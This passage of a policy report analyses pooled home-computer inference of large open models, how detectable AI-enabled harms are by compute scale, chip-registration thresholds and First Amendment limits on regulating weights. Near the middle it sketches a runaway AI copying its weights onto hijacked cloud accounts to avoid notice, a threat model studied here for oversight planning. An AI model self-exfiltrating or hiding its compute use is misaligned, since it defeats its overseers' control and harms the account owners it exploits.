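1. The user's computer finds a fast chain of machines that together hold every layer.
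2. It converts the prompt into lists of numbers, called activations, and sends them to the first machine.
3. Each machine runs its layers and passes new activations to the next.
4. The user's computer turns the final output into a token, then sends that token through the whole chain to get the next one.

The machines store the conversation so far, so each round only has to transmit the newest token. The user's computer also keeps a copy of what it sent, which a replacement can use to catch up if a machine drops out.

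### Why one conversation is slow

The time per token is roughly

time = C + H × (L + s ÷ b)

where C is the total computing time, H the number of hops between machines, L the delay on each hop, s the size of the activations and b the bandwidth.

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) puts the activations passed between computers at only 24 KiB per token for a model the size of GPT-3, which takes about 2 ms to send at 100 megabits per second. Most of the communication delay comes from latency, the time a signal takes to arrive regardless of bandwidth. A fair guess for latency between homes in different cities is 30 ms.

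Kimi K3 would need at least 49 RTX 5090s, so each token would make 49 hops, counting the return to the user. The cards would need about 33 ms in total to read the weights that one token uses. If K3's activations are also about 24 KiB, a token takes

33 + 49 × (30 + 2) ≈ 1,600 ms

and a 500-token answer takes over 13 minutes. Connections ten times faster would save less than a tenth of a second per token, while halving the delay would nearly double the speed.

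Borzunov and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 when they used Petals to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 12 simulated servers. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth didn't change the speed, which stayed at 1.24 tokens a second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms reduced the speed to 0.57. On 14 real machines in Europe and North America, Petals ran at 0.83 tokens a second. That was still several times faster than using one graphics card and swapping layers in from ordinary memory, which could reach 0.18 at best.

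Quantization helps by reducing the number of hops. The 594 GB copy of Kimi K3 would fit on 19 cards and take about 0.6 seconds per token.

### Why many conversations can share the chain

During a single conversation, most of the machines are idle at any moment, so they can process other people's tokens. When eight people used a 12-server Petals network at once, each lost only about 20% of their speed. Together they generated tokens about 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 times as fast as one person using the network alone.

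Bandwidth matters more in a busy network because each hop carries everyone's activations. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran 32 requests at once through three machines in different American states. Sending data between them took 56.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% in a data centre. Their system, BloomBee, compresses the activations and sends some while the graphics cards are still computing others. It reached 67 tokens a second, or about two per request, with connections slowed to 20 megabits a second. But the machines in that test were in one data centre, so it left out the delay between distant homes. Chen and colleagues recommend the system for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents.

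### What clever software can and can't fix

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its experts for each token, so reading the weights takes about 33 ms per token instead of 870 ms. The number of hops between machines stays the same because the machines still have to hold all the experts.

Putting the experts of one layer on different machines can make things worse. *OrderMoE* (2026) explains that a token then has to travel to whichever server holds the expert it needs, which can happen at every layer. Mesh LLM, an open-source project, avoids this by giving each machine the shared parts of the model, the most important experts and some of the rest, so no data crosses between machines while the model generates text. But each machine has to hold much more than a thin slice of the model, and a token can't reach experts stored elsewhere, which presumably lowers quality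 somewhat.

Speculative decoding attacks the delay directly. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip through the chain. If D is the total time per hop, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, estimate in effect that *k* accepted tokens take

kC + HD instead of k(C + HD)

If four tokens were accepted, the Kimi K3 pool would generate them in about 1.7 seconds instead of 6.4. Song and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 2.59 times, but they used data-centre chips with very fast connections and a model small enough to fit on one gaming card.

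The guesses made in speculative decoding also add to the traffic, since the network has to carry the wrong ones too. With 32 requests at once, BloomBee used the technique only at data-centre speeds and switched it off at 500 megabits per second and below. Speculative decoding doesn't necessarily help volunteers catch up, because companies that host models benefit from it too. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that it doubles throughput for a 405-billion-parameter model at the same cost per token.

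### Machines in the same room

The best recent results come from machines a few metres apart. In *Cascadia* (October 2026), Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam ran Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on eleven PCs with 64 GB of memory each, connected by ordinary office network cables. One of the three works for Intel, which makes the PCs' chips. A single conversation ran at about 8 tokens a second with speculative decoding. With 88 conversations at once, the PCs produced 60 tokens a second in total, but each user typically waited 35 seconds for the first token. Long prompts were a bigger problem. A prompt of 4,000 tokens took 75 seconds to process, and one of 64,000 took nearly two hours.

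Exo, which is popular with hobbyists, also connects devices on a local network. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested it on a stack of Macs lent by Apple and worth just under $40,000. Four of them ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, at 28.3 tokens a second, according to AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, reports that a new type of connection cut the delay between Macs by 99% and raised Kimi K2's speed from 5 to 25 tokens a second.

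| System | Model | Machines | Connection | Tokens per second, one conversation | Tokens per second, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 on two continents | internet | 0.83 | not given |
| BloomBee | LLaMA, 30 billion | three RTX 5090s | slowed to 20 megabits | about 2, with 32 running | 67 |
| Cascadia | Inkling, 975 billion | 11 PCs | office network | 8 alone, 0.7 with 88 running | 60 |
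| Exo | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | four Macs | direct cables | 28 | not given |

### Which networks of strangers exist?

Claims about public networks are often stronger than the evidence. Petals advertised up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, but its developers' published test of that model reached 2.3 on three modest data-centre cards. Faster cards might explain the gap. The project now appears inactive, as SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop* lists the last change to the code as two years old.

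*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested its system on seven gaming cards in data centres, about 10 ms apart, though it describes them as "real volunteer nodes". The model had 32 billion parameters, so it would have fitted on one RTX 5090 at 4 bits per parameter.

Mesh LLM lets strangers join public networks, but a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Mesh LLM* noticed that it published little about speed. The only figure the commenter found was 16 tokens a second for a 235-billion-parameter model on two machines, with no description of the machines or their connection.

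Some networks pay people in cryptocurrency tokens or internal credits for the use of their hardware. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose such a market and describe BeeNet, a live service that pays in credits. They sent BeeNet 32 requests, and all succeeded. But every reply carried the same hardware label, so the test couldn't show how many independent owners were taking part, if any.

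The pay is also poor. At BeeNet's prices an owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens, while Lin and Zhang estimate that the electricity to generate them costs 7.8 cents when the owner serves one conversation at a time. An owner makes money only by serving several requests at once. Lin and Zhang therefore suggest starting with models that fit on a single card, which avoids splitting models.

Volunteers also turn their computers off. If each of 49 cards were available 90% of the time, all 49 would be available only

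0.9^49 ≈ 0.6%

of the time. Three copies of each slice would raise this to about 95%, if failures were independent, but that takes 147 cards. Buying them would cost about $735,000, more than a server that runs Kimi K3 by itself. No test in the table used more than 14 machines.

### Strangers inside the network

Borzunov and colleagues warned in 2022 that whoever holds the first layers can reconstruct the user's prompt from the activations. They advised people with sensitive data to use only machines they trust or to set up a private network. A hospital therefore couldn't responsibly send patient records through a public pool. Criminals would also risk exposure, because police could add a good graphics card to the pool and collect the prompts that reach it. Users could run the first few layers themselves, which would make prompts harder to recover, though perhaps not impossible.

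A machine's owner can also return false results, to sabotage someone's answer or to get paid without doing the work. Checking an answer fully means computing it again. Lin and Zhang propose holding back each owner's pay for a week and rechecking a few random jobs. An owner caught cheating would lose everything held back. Suppose a recheck has a 90% chance of catching a false result, and an owner's machine does 2,000 jobs a day. The owner then has the pay for 14,000 jobs at stake, so rechecking about one job in 12,600 is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

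The scheme fails if its checks flag too many honest workers as cheats. Lin and Zhang calculate that the false-alarm rate must stay below 0.9% if workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to these mistakes. Keeping the rate that low may be hard when different graphics cards give slightly different answers to the same prompt.

Such checks also bring back some of the records that self-hosting avoids. The service has to keep the prompts until the checking period ends, and an investigator could ask for them.

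### Who could a regulator approach?

A paid network gives regulators the most places to intervene. In Lin and Zhang's design, a gateway assigns jobs, a relay connects the home machines, and a settler releases payments. One company may do all three at first, and a court could order it to identify participants or refuse to run a model. Lin and Zhang want to hand these roles to independent parties over time, so that the network can survive the loss of any one operator. Paid participants may also lose the EU AI Act's exemption for personal use.

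Volunteer networks give regulators fewer points of control. Petals machines use a central monitor to check whether others can reach them before they announce that they are online, but anyone can run a copy of the monitor. Mesh LLM users can find public networks through Nostr, a system of independently run message relays, or join a private one by invitation, according to Mesh LLM's website. The machines then connect directly over encrypted links (McKelvey, 2026).

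Stopping the software's developers would do little to keep others from using the code once it is public. The Petals developers appear to have moved on, but Chen and colleagues built BloomBee on the Petals code.

Internet providers could block known relays, but they would struggle to recognise a pool's traffic. One conversation with the Kimi K3 pool would send less data per second than a music stream. A provider could make a pool unusable by adding 100 ms of delay to every connection between homes, but this would also spoil video calls and online games.

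Individual participants in a public network are easier to find. Petals machines announce to the network which layers they hold, so an investigator who joined could probably list their internet addresses. Members of a private group would be much harder to identify.

The history of file-sharing suggests that operators are a better target than individual users. Napster, which kept a central index of its users' music, shut down in 2001 after record companies won an injunction. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that companies that promoted software for copyright infringement could be liable even if they kept no central index, and Grokster closed that year. A court shut down LimeWire in October 2010. The market research firm NPD estimated that the share of American internet users who downloaded music through such networks fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010, though legal alternatives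 had also improved. By contrast, the record industry took legal action against roughly 35,000 individuals between 2003 and 2008 without stopping the practice, then gave up on mass lawsuits. Action against operators did not always work either, as the Pirate Bay stayed online after a Swedish court convicted the people behind it in 2009.

The Grokster ruling depended on users breaking copyright law, while running an open-weight model is generally legal, so a government would first need to make some use of these pools an offence. But a pool is easier to disrupt than a file-sharing network. Someone who has finished downloading a song no longer needs the network, while someone using a pooled model needs every slice for every token, so removing all the machines that hold one slice stops everyone.

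### Does pooling give anyone new access?

Pooling home computers over the internet gives very few people access they don't already have. Eight rented B300s cost about $87 an hour and can serve 16 conversations with Kimi K3, without dozens of strangers handling the prompts. Someone who wants privacy can run a smaller model at home. Pooling is left with people who need a very large model, can't afford or don't want to rent a server, and can wait. At 1.6 seconds per token, the Kimi K3 pool would give them 54,000 tokens a day, but they would first have to find 49 suitable cards whose owners would keep them running.

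Pooling PCs within one building does widen access. An office or school that already has eleven suitable PCs can run a model of nearly a trillion parameters without renting anything or buying an AI server. On memory alone, the 594 GB copy of Kimi K3 would also just fit on them. The PCs have ordinary consumer chips, and no cloud company or outside volunteer needs to know what they are running.

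## Which harms need enough inference to be noticed?

Only harms that need thousands of chips at once would use enough computing power for an outsider to notice. A gaming PC can generate all the messages for a fraud against one victim in a few hours, and one server can generate a million personalised emails in under a week. Outsiders first notice harms of this size through their effects, such as a bank transfer or a wave of spam.

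### Tokens, machines and power

A simple model is enough to sort harms by scale. If a harm takes T tokens and each machine writes v tokens a second, then n machines need a time t such that

n × t = T ÷ v

If each machine draws P kilowatts, the group draws n × P while it runs and uses n × t × P of energy in total.

Fifty tokens a second is a cautious estimate for one gaming PC running a 30-billion-parameter model. The card's memory would allow up to 119 tokens a second, and four linked Macs reached 28 with a far larger model. For Kimi K3 on a server with eight B300s, a fair guess is 16 simultaneous conversations at about 60 tokens a second each, or roughly 1,000 tokens a second in total. A thousand B300s would make 125 such servers.

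| | Gaming PC, 30 billion parameters | One server, Kimi K3 | 1,000 chips, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 50 | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| Tokens per day | 4.3 million | 86 million | 10.8 billion |
| Power, without cooling | 0.6 kW | 15 kW | 1.9 MW |
| Similar load | a vacuum cleaner | two home car chargers | 1,500 American homes |
| Rent per day | none | $2,100 | $260,000 |

All three speeds could be several times higher if the machines handled more requests at once. The model also leaves out reading time. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps with software tools, reads far more than it writes. But *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes agent workloads in which the hardware can reuse stored results for over 95% of the text.

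A million emails of 500 tokens each come to 500 million tokens. One server needs 5.8 days to write them and 125 servers need 67 minutes, but both use about 2,100 kilowatt-hours. A gaming PC would take 116 days and use about $290 of electricity at 18 cents a kilowatt-hour. Someone who can wait draws very little power at any moment, but a deadline can make a job noticeable even when its total size wouldn't.

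### What can anyone detect from outside?

A gaming card running day and night uses about 410 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly what an electric car needs to drive 1,300 miles. The power company could see the increase, but it would have no reason to suspect AI.

A server would stand out more in a house than in an office building, because its fans are loud and the owner would probably need new wiring.

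Even when police find an unusual load, they may misread it. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit they took for a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had picked up a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin. Courts also limit what police may measure from outside a home.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how small a site investigators could find. They measure sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do as many operations per second. Sites with 100,000 are easy to find from their buildings and power use, and intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find a site with 1,000, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. A B300 does about 2.3 times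 as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the thousand-chip cluster is equivalent to about 2,300 H100s and the eight-chip server to about 18.

For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely more on records and people than on sensors. Governments could examine distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, protect whistleblowers and require owners to report their chips. These methods work best against organisations with employees and suppliers, and are much less likely to expose one person who bought a second-hand server.

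### Sorting harms by scale

The sizes below are assumptions for comparison, and real cases vary a lot.

| Harm and assumed size | Tokens | Gaming PC | One server | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to one would-be attacker, 200 long answers | 200,000 | about an hour | about an hour | no faster |
| Fraud against one victim, 100 short messages a day for 90 days | 450,000 | 2.5 hours | 2 hours | no faster |
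| One million personalised emails | 500 million | 116 days | 6 days | 67 minutes |
| 10,000 fake accounts posting 20 times a day for a month | 600 million | 139 days | 7 days | 80 minutes |
| 100 agents searching for software flaws for a month | 16 billion | 10 years | 6 months | 35 hours |
| 100,000 agents doing AI research for a month | 16 trillion | not feasible | not feasible | 4 years |

More chips don't speed up the first two much, because a single conversation has to produce its tokens one after another.

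#### Harms that need very little

Abusive images of real people need the least computing. Many image models are small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, which can make a picture in seconds. The best evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. In 2023, it found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of these and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make the images offline, with no opportunity for detection. It has since reported a shift to video, finding 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

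These figures count what analysts found, so they may reflect changes in where the IWF looked as well as in what people made. They also leave out images the maker never shared. A case usually comes to light when someone uploads or trades the images, a victim learns of them, or police search a device for another reason.

The first visible sign of fraud against one victim is a payment. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. A call like that needs a convincing fake for less than an hour, which takes too little computing for anyone to detect. The main uncertainty is how many frauds involve AI, because a victim may never learn who or what wrote the messages.

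Advice to someone planning an attack is the hardest of these harms to study. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained publicly available information, so it isn't clear how much they helped him. The company could look up his account, but a self-hosted model would have left records only on his own devices, if anywhere. The first outward sign of such a plan may be a purchase, a remark to a friend or the attack itself.

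#### Harms that grow with volume

Mass phishing, or tricking many people into giving up passwords or money, needs more inference but still not much. In a small 2024 test by Fred Heiding and colleagues, about 54% of the people who received personalised messages written by AI clicked on the link, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. That rate probably wouldn't hold for a million strangers. The attacker would also have to deliver a million messages, and email companies would probably notice those well before anyone noticed the server running the model.

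Persuasion campaigns are similar. Generating the month of posts in the table would occupy about a quarter of one server, or five gaming PCs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, which found that training for persuasion could make a small open model about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. But the participants were paid to read and reply. A campaign has to find its own audience, and a social media company is likely to detect the fake accounts it uses for this first.

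Continuous searches for software flaws take the most inference of the three. A hundred agents need about six servers, which a criminal group could obtain and which are too few to stand out. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) gives the best indication of how many flaws AI can find. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month.

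Defenders had found and fixed those flaws, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. When an attacker searches a private copy of the software for flaws, no one outside can tell until the attacker uses one against someone and the victim notices.

#### Harms that would need large fleets

Some people worry that a company or government could secretly automate AI research by having agents design and test better AI systems. Running 100,000 agents on models like Kimi K3 would take about 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips drawing 94 megawatts. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 115,000 H100s, and Scher and colleagues consider sites of that size easy to find.

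A smaller project would be much harder to spot. A thousand agents need only 63 servers, drawing less than a megawatt, and might still outnumber the researchers at many AI companies. But they would also need chips for their experiments, because a new training method is of little use until someone tests it. This suggests that chip purchases and training runs would reveal the project before its inference did. The number of experiments the agents would need is very uncertain.

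The other fear is a runaway AI, a model that copies its own weights to new machines and keeps running outside anyone's control. One copy of Kimi K3 needs a server, which rents for about $87 an hour, and the model would have to earn or steal that money. A million copies working at once, at 16 to a server, would need 500,000 chips and about 940 megawatts. Nobody could hide that in one place, but the model could spread its copies over thousands of hijacked cloud accounts. The first signs would then probably be unexplained bills and slowdowns.

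The evidence is mostly estimates because there is no record of a real fleet to study. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that chips produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the upper limit at nearly two billion with cheaper models. Nearly all that capacity will be in large data centres. A runaway AI could therefore run many copies of itself only by using computers whose owners would notice the loss, or by persuading the owners to let it stay.

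### What is known about open models in real attacks

Attackers use open models, but public evidence rarely shows where those models run. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which let an AI agent run the steps of an attack, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." These resellers sell unauthorised access to company-hosted models.

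The statement therefore covers both open models and hosted ones, and the provider of a hosted model can still close the reseller's account. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used each kind, or how many of the open models ran on the attackers' own hardware instead of a commercial host's.

The agency did say that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. This fits Horne's remark three weeks earlier, since AI can speed up attacks on poorly protected systems without any newly discovered flaws. The agency also found the attacks noisy and so easy to detect, though it warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. The noise comes from the agents trying one thing after another in the victims' networks and is unrelated to how much power the attackers' computers draw.

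The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, saying that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting governments, police and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). It named no culprits and announced no arrests. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" automated attacks, without giving a number.

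Agencies in both Britain and America singled out ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing network security that attackers began to abuse within weeks of its July release. It was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the tool.

The code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried ARTEX after 8 October, but ARTEX kept spreading, much as published weights can after a host removes them. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them (90%) had first appeared after that date. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so the figure isn't a count of attackers. It also doesn't show which models the operators used, because ARTEX is a framework and not a model.

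Investigators have named the model in a few cases, usually because the malware contained its name. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that sent requests to Alibaba's open model Qwen through Hugging Face, so the attackers hadn't hosted the model themselves. A month later the security company ESET announced PromptLock, apparently the first AI-driven ransomware, which used an open-weight OpenAI model through the self-hosting program Ollama. PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

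It is unknown how often investigators can tell which model an attacker used. The NCSC gave no figure, and the FBI gave no count of incidents. If the model runs on the attacker's side, the victim's logs record the commands that arrive but not what wrote them. Known cases are also skewed towards hosted models, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI search their own records for misuse and publish what they find. A lack of confirmed self-hosted attacks is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

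*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other traces of ARTEX for defenders to look for, and recommended automatic containment of attacks and human approval of payments. None of these measures requires knowing which model the attacker is running.

### Could governments register small clusters?

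If nobody can detect a small cluster from outside, a government could require its owner to declare it. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI that is smarter than humans in every field. Its draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be housed in a declared, monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to list the chips' locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where possible, and would update the list at least every 90 days. An owner might have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents.

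Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 H100s mainly with training in mind. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, above which the treaty requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, above which it bans training. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. They concede that governments couldn't stop people from using open weights that are already public. The treaty would instead prevent large modifications to those models, but removing a model's safety training takes far too little computing to count as a large modification.

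For inference, the line falls in an awkward place:

| Hardware | What it can run | H100-equivalents | Above 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming PC | a model with 30 billion parameters | about 0.1 to 0.3 | no |
| Eight H100s | a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits | 8 | no |
| Six B300s | Kimi K3, with little room to spare | about 14 | no |
| Eight B300s | Kimi K3 | about 18 | yes |
| 32 H100s | Kimi K3 | 32 | yes |

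The gaming PC's figure is based on MIRI's statement that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An owner with eight B300s could get under the threshold by removing two and still run Kimi K3 for a few people. Lowering the threshold to 8 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues think may become necessary, would cover the six-chip setup but not a single workstation running a heavily compressed copy of the model.

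How many owners would have to register is hard to estimate. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 3% of them belong to owners of small clusters, and these average 40 each. Then

20,000,000 × 0.03 ÷ 40 = 15,000 owners

A share of 1% would give 5,000 chip owners, and 10% would give 50,000. Most would presumably be companies, universities and government bodies. By comparison, Scher and colleagues note that international inspectors monitor over 700 nuclear facilities. A register of 15,000 owners would be large but manageable, at least if most of them only had to file a form. Including gaming PCs would bring the register to millions of owners, nearly all households with no connection to any of these harms.

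A register would give investigators a list of who owns powerful servers, which could help once they had traced an attack to a town or company. It would be less useful for finding the attacker, since a criminal has little reason to register. Under the draft, governments should make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, which partly addresses this problem. A single B300 would exceed that threshold, and sellers are easier to check than buyers. But sales records don't cover chips that people already own, and they become unreliable as chips change hands.

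### Do falling costs move any fixed line?

Critics of a fixed line reply that a given amount of hardware can do more every year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

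These figures are prices, but someone with their own server needs to know how much hardware a task takes. A company may cut its prices because of competition or a willingness to lose money, even if its model needs as many chips as before. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes and finds that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year overall. For open models alone, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes about a threefold annual improvement to more efficient algorithms.

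Even that is fast enough to undermine a fixed line. If a capability needs 16 H100-equivalents today and the requirement shrinks threefold a year, then after y years it needs

16 ÷ 3^y

which gives about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. After about three and a half years it would be down to a third of an H100, the upper end of MIRI's range for consumer hardware. A regulator who wanted to keep covering the same capability would have to lower the line until it reached ordinary homes.

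The calculation is probably too pessimistic about timing. Memory often limits what a private owner can run, and a model that does less arithmetic, such as Kimi K3, doesn't necessarily need less memory. Small models may also match larger ones on benchmarks without being as good at long, difficult tasks.

Measuring hardware in operations per second can also understate growth in inference capacity. Scher and colleagues argue that operations matter more than memory and other chip features, which is reasonable for training. For inference, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* also counts memory and the connections between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this broader measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing grew 2.6-fold. A fixed threshold in operations per second would therefore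 have allowed nearly 1.8 times as much inference at the end of that year as at the start.

To deal with this, MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research into better algorithms and let a technical body lower the threshold. Without the research restrictions, the threshold would have to keep falling. But governments may not accept these restrictions, and Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

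Falling costs matter less for harms that depend on having more computing than others. A secret project racing to build better AI has to compete with companies that are also getting more out of each chip, so it may still need tens of thousands of chips in 2029. A fraudster only needs a model good enough to fool one person. Once a gaming PC can run one, further efficiency gains save little on electricity, but they let the fraudster deceive many more people at once with the same PC.

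## What civil liberties stand against controlling private computation?

American free-speech law makes it hard to ban the publication of model weights, and the law on searches makes it hard to look for people who run models at home. Property rights are a weaker objection, because governments can restrict dangerous uses of things people own and can pay for what they take. Whoever decides which models other people's machines may run could also abuse that power, and this objection applies even if every court upholds the scheme. All these objections are much stronger for a gaming PC than for a large cluster or a cloud company.

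### When does code count as speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". In the 1990s, when American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, courts first had to decide whether the amendment covers software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence.

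An appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The judges found that cryptographers use source code to share ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion and applicants too little protection. The ruling never became binding precedent, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

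In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the film studios' case against the magazine *2600* over DeCSS, the appeals court accepted that the program was partly speech. It still upheld the order to take the program down, because section 1201, the copy-protection law, targeted what the program did when run, not any idea it expressed. Judge Pillard (2024), writing for the appeals court in Washington, rejected the argument that section 1201 was so plainly unconstitutional that it could not be applied to anyone.

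The government can restrict code that counts as speech, but the justification it needs depends on what the law targets. A law that targets a message or topic must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws pass. A law that targets what a program does usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest.

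### Are weights speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and there are arguments for and against treating weights as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, because people discuss training algorithms with each other but don't discuss trillions of parameters one by one. The paper interprets *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, although the 1999 opinion expressly left that question open. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) also argues that weights mainly serve as instructions for machines.

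An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech", fully protected by strict scrutiny, though it admits that this is contestable. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the public's right to information and a right to editorial control.

Weights could be protected speech even though nobody can read them, since a music file is also a long list of numbers and the First Amendment protects music. But a music file contains a particular song that somebody wanted others to hear, while the developer of a model doesn't know whether a user will use its weights to produce a poem, a tax return or working malware. This difference makes Rozenshtein's view somewhat more convincing for weights as a whole.

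Even so, a government that banned a model for criticising the president would be suppressing speech under either view. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answers are often not a message from any human, but it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

Safety tests fall somewhere in between. A rule for all models above a certain training compute applies regardless of what they say. A rule against models that explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of their answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive. They point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

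### What a licence to publish would need

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme for them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because the protections would burden regulators far less than losing the whole scheme in court.

Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts already require when a licence restricts speech: officials must follow clear standards, they must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal there. A scheme that let officials reject a model as "contrary to the national interest" and set no deadline would have much the same faults that the judges found in *Bernstein*.

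Speed is especially important when licensing model weights, because a model might be outdated after six months in review. But officials who rush could approve a dangerous model that nobody can recall. A fixed deadline of several weeks, extended only if tests find a specific danger, would be a reasonable compromise.

Court orders are also of little use after publication. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Blackman (2020), a lawyer in a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns, recalls winning in three courts before a fourth blocked the settlement that allowed their release, by which time the files were already online.

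### Publishing, possessing and running a model

Publishing weights gives them to other people, so it is the act that looks most like speech. It is also the act the government has the best reason to control, because publication can't be undone.

A government that wanted to ban possession of a model's weights would probably have to show that having the file causes harm, which would be difficult if most owners use it for ordinary work. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information, including foreign propaganda, and ruled in 1969 that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene films at home. In 1990 it allowed states to ban possession of child sexual abuse images, partly because the market for them harms children.

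Running a model can be either speech or conduct. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people make with a model as their own speech, amplified by a tool. A ban on running a model would then affect everyone who writes with it, much as a ban on printing presses would. But the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who uses the model to break into a hospital's network, even if the model's instructions were written text.

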